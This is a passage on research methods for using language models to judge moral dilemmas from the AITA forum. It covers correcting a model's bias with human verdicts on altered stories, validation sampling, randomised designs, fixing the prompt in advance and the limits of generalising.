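Above all, the correction requires human verdicts on the *altered* stories. AITA has hundreds of thousands of verdicts, but only on the original stories. Suppose the forum blames 30% of authors in the original stories, while the model blames 38% of them and 52% after the anger edit. The model is then eight points too harsh on the originals. Subtracting eight points from both of its figures gives 30% and 44%, so the effect is still 14 points. If people would blame 36% of the authors in the angry versions, the true effect is six points, which can't be learned from the forum's data. Guo and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues took their verdicts on altered posts from models, so their effects can't be corrected this way until people judge those posts too.

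*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) provides a general econometric framework for research with these models. It distinguishes prediction, where the main requirement is that the researcher's test data did not leak into the model's training, from estimation, where the model's output replaces a measurement. For estimation, researchers need a validation sample with the real measurement to assess the model's errors. Using a model's moral verdicts to draw conclusions about people is estimation, and the real measurement is a person's verdict on the same text.

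The validation posts must be a random sample of the collection, or the analyst must know each post's chance of selection and adjust for it. If people judge only short or uncontested posts, the model's error on those may differ from its error on the rest. Age matters too, because a model may have memorised verdicts on posts from 2019 but not on posts from last month, so a correction measured on new posts might not fit old ones.

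Each person should see only one version of a given story, chosen at random. Someone who reads the same quarrel with both a male and a female narrator will guess the purpose and may take care to answer consistently. People and the model must also judge identical texts on the same scale, with the model version and prompt unchanged across both samples. If the study tells the model about the design, it should do so for all 10,400 stories, but it should still not tell the readers.

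Researchers should choose the prompt before they look at the validation verdicts. If they tried 20 prompts and kept the one that best matched people on the 400 stories, the model's error would look smaller than it is on the other 10,000. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, address a similar problem when a model proposes how two groups of texts differ. They give the model one part of the data, archive its proposals, and only then have a person score the held-out texts. A judge-model study could use 100 of the 400 human-judged stories to choose the prompt and the other 300 for the correction.

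The corrected number is an estimate for people like those who supplied the human verdicts. If they were American survey participants, it is not an estimate for the forum's mostly young users or for readers in another country. It is also only an average across topics. With ten equally common topics, each would have 40 human-judged stories, and the margin for a single topic would be about ±0.13, which is wider than the effect in the example.

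The correction of −0.08 applies only to this edit. A model that overreacts to anger may underreact to a broken promise. GPT-4o mini, for example, underreacted when "wrongfully" became "rightfully". Correcting for a different edit, such as changing the narrator's gender, would require a new set of human verdicts.
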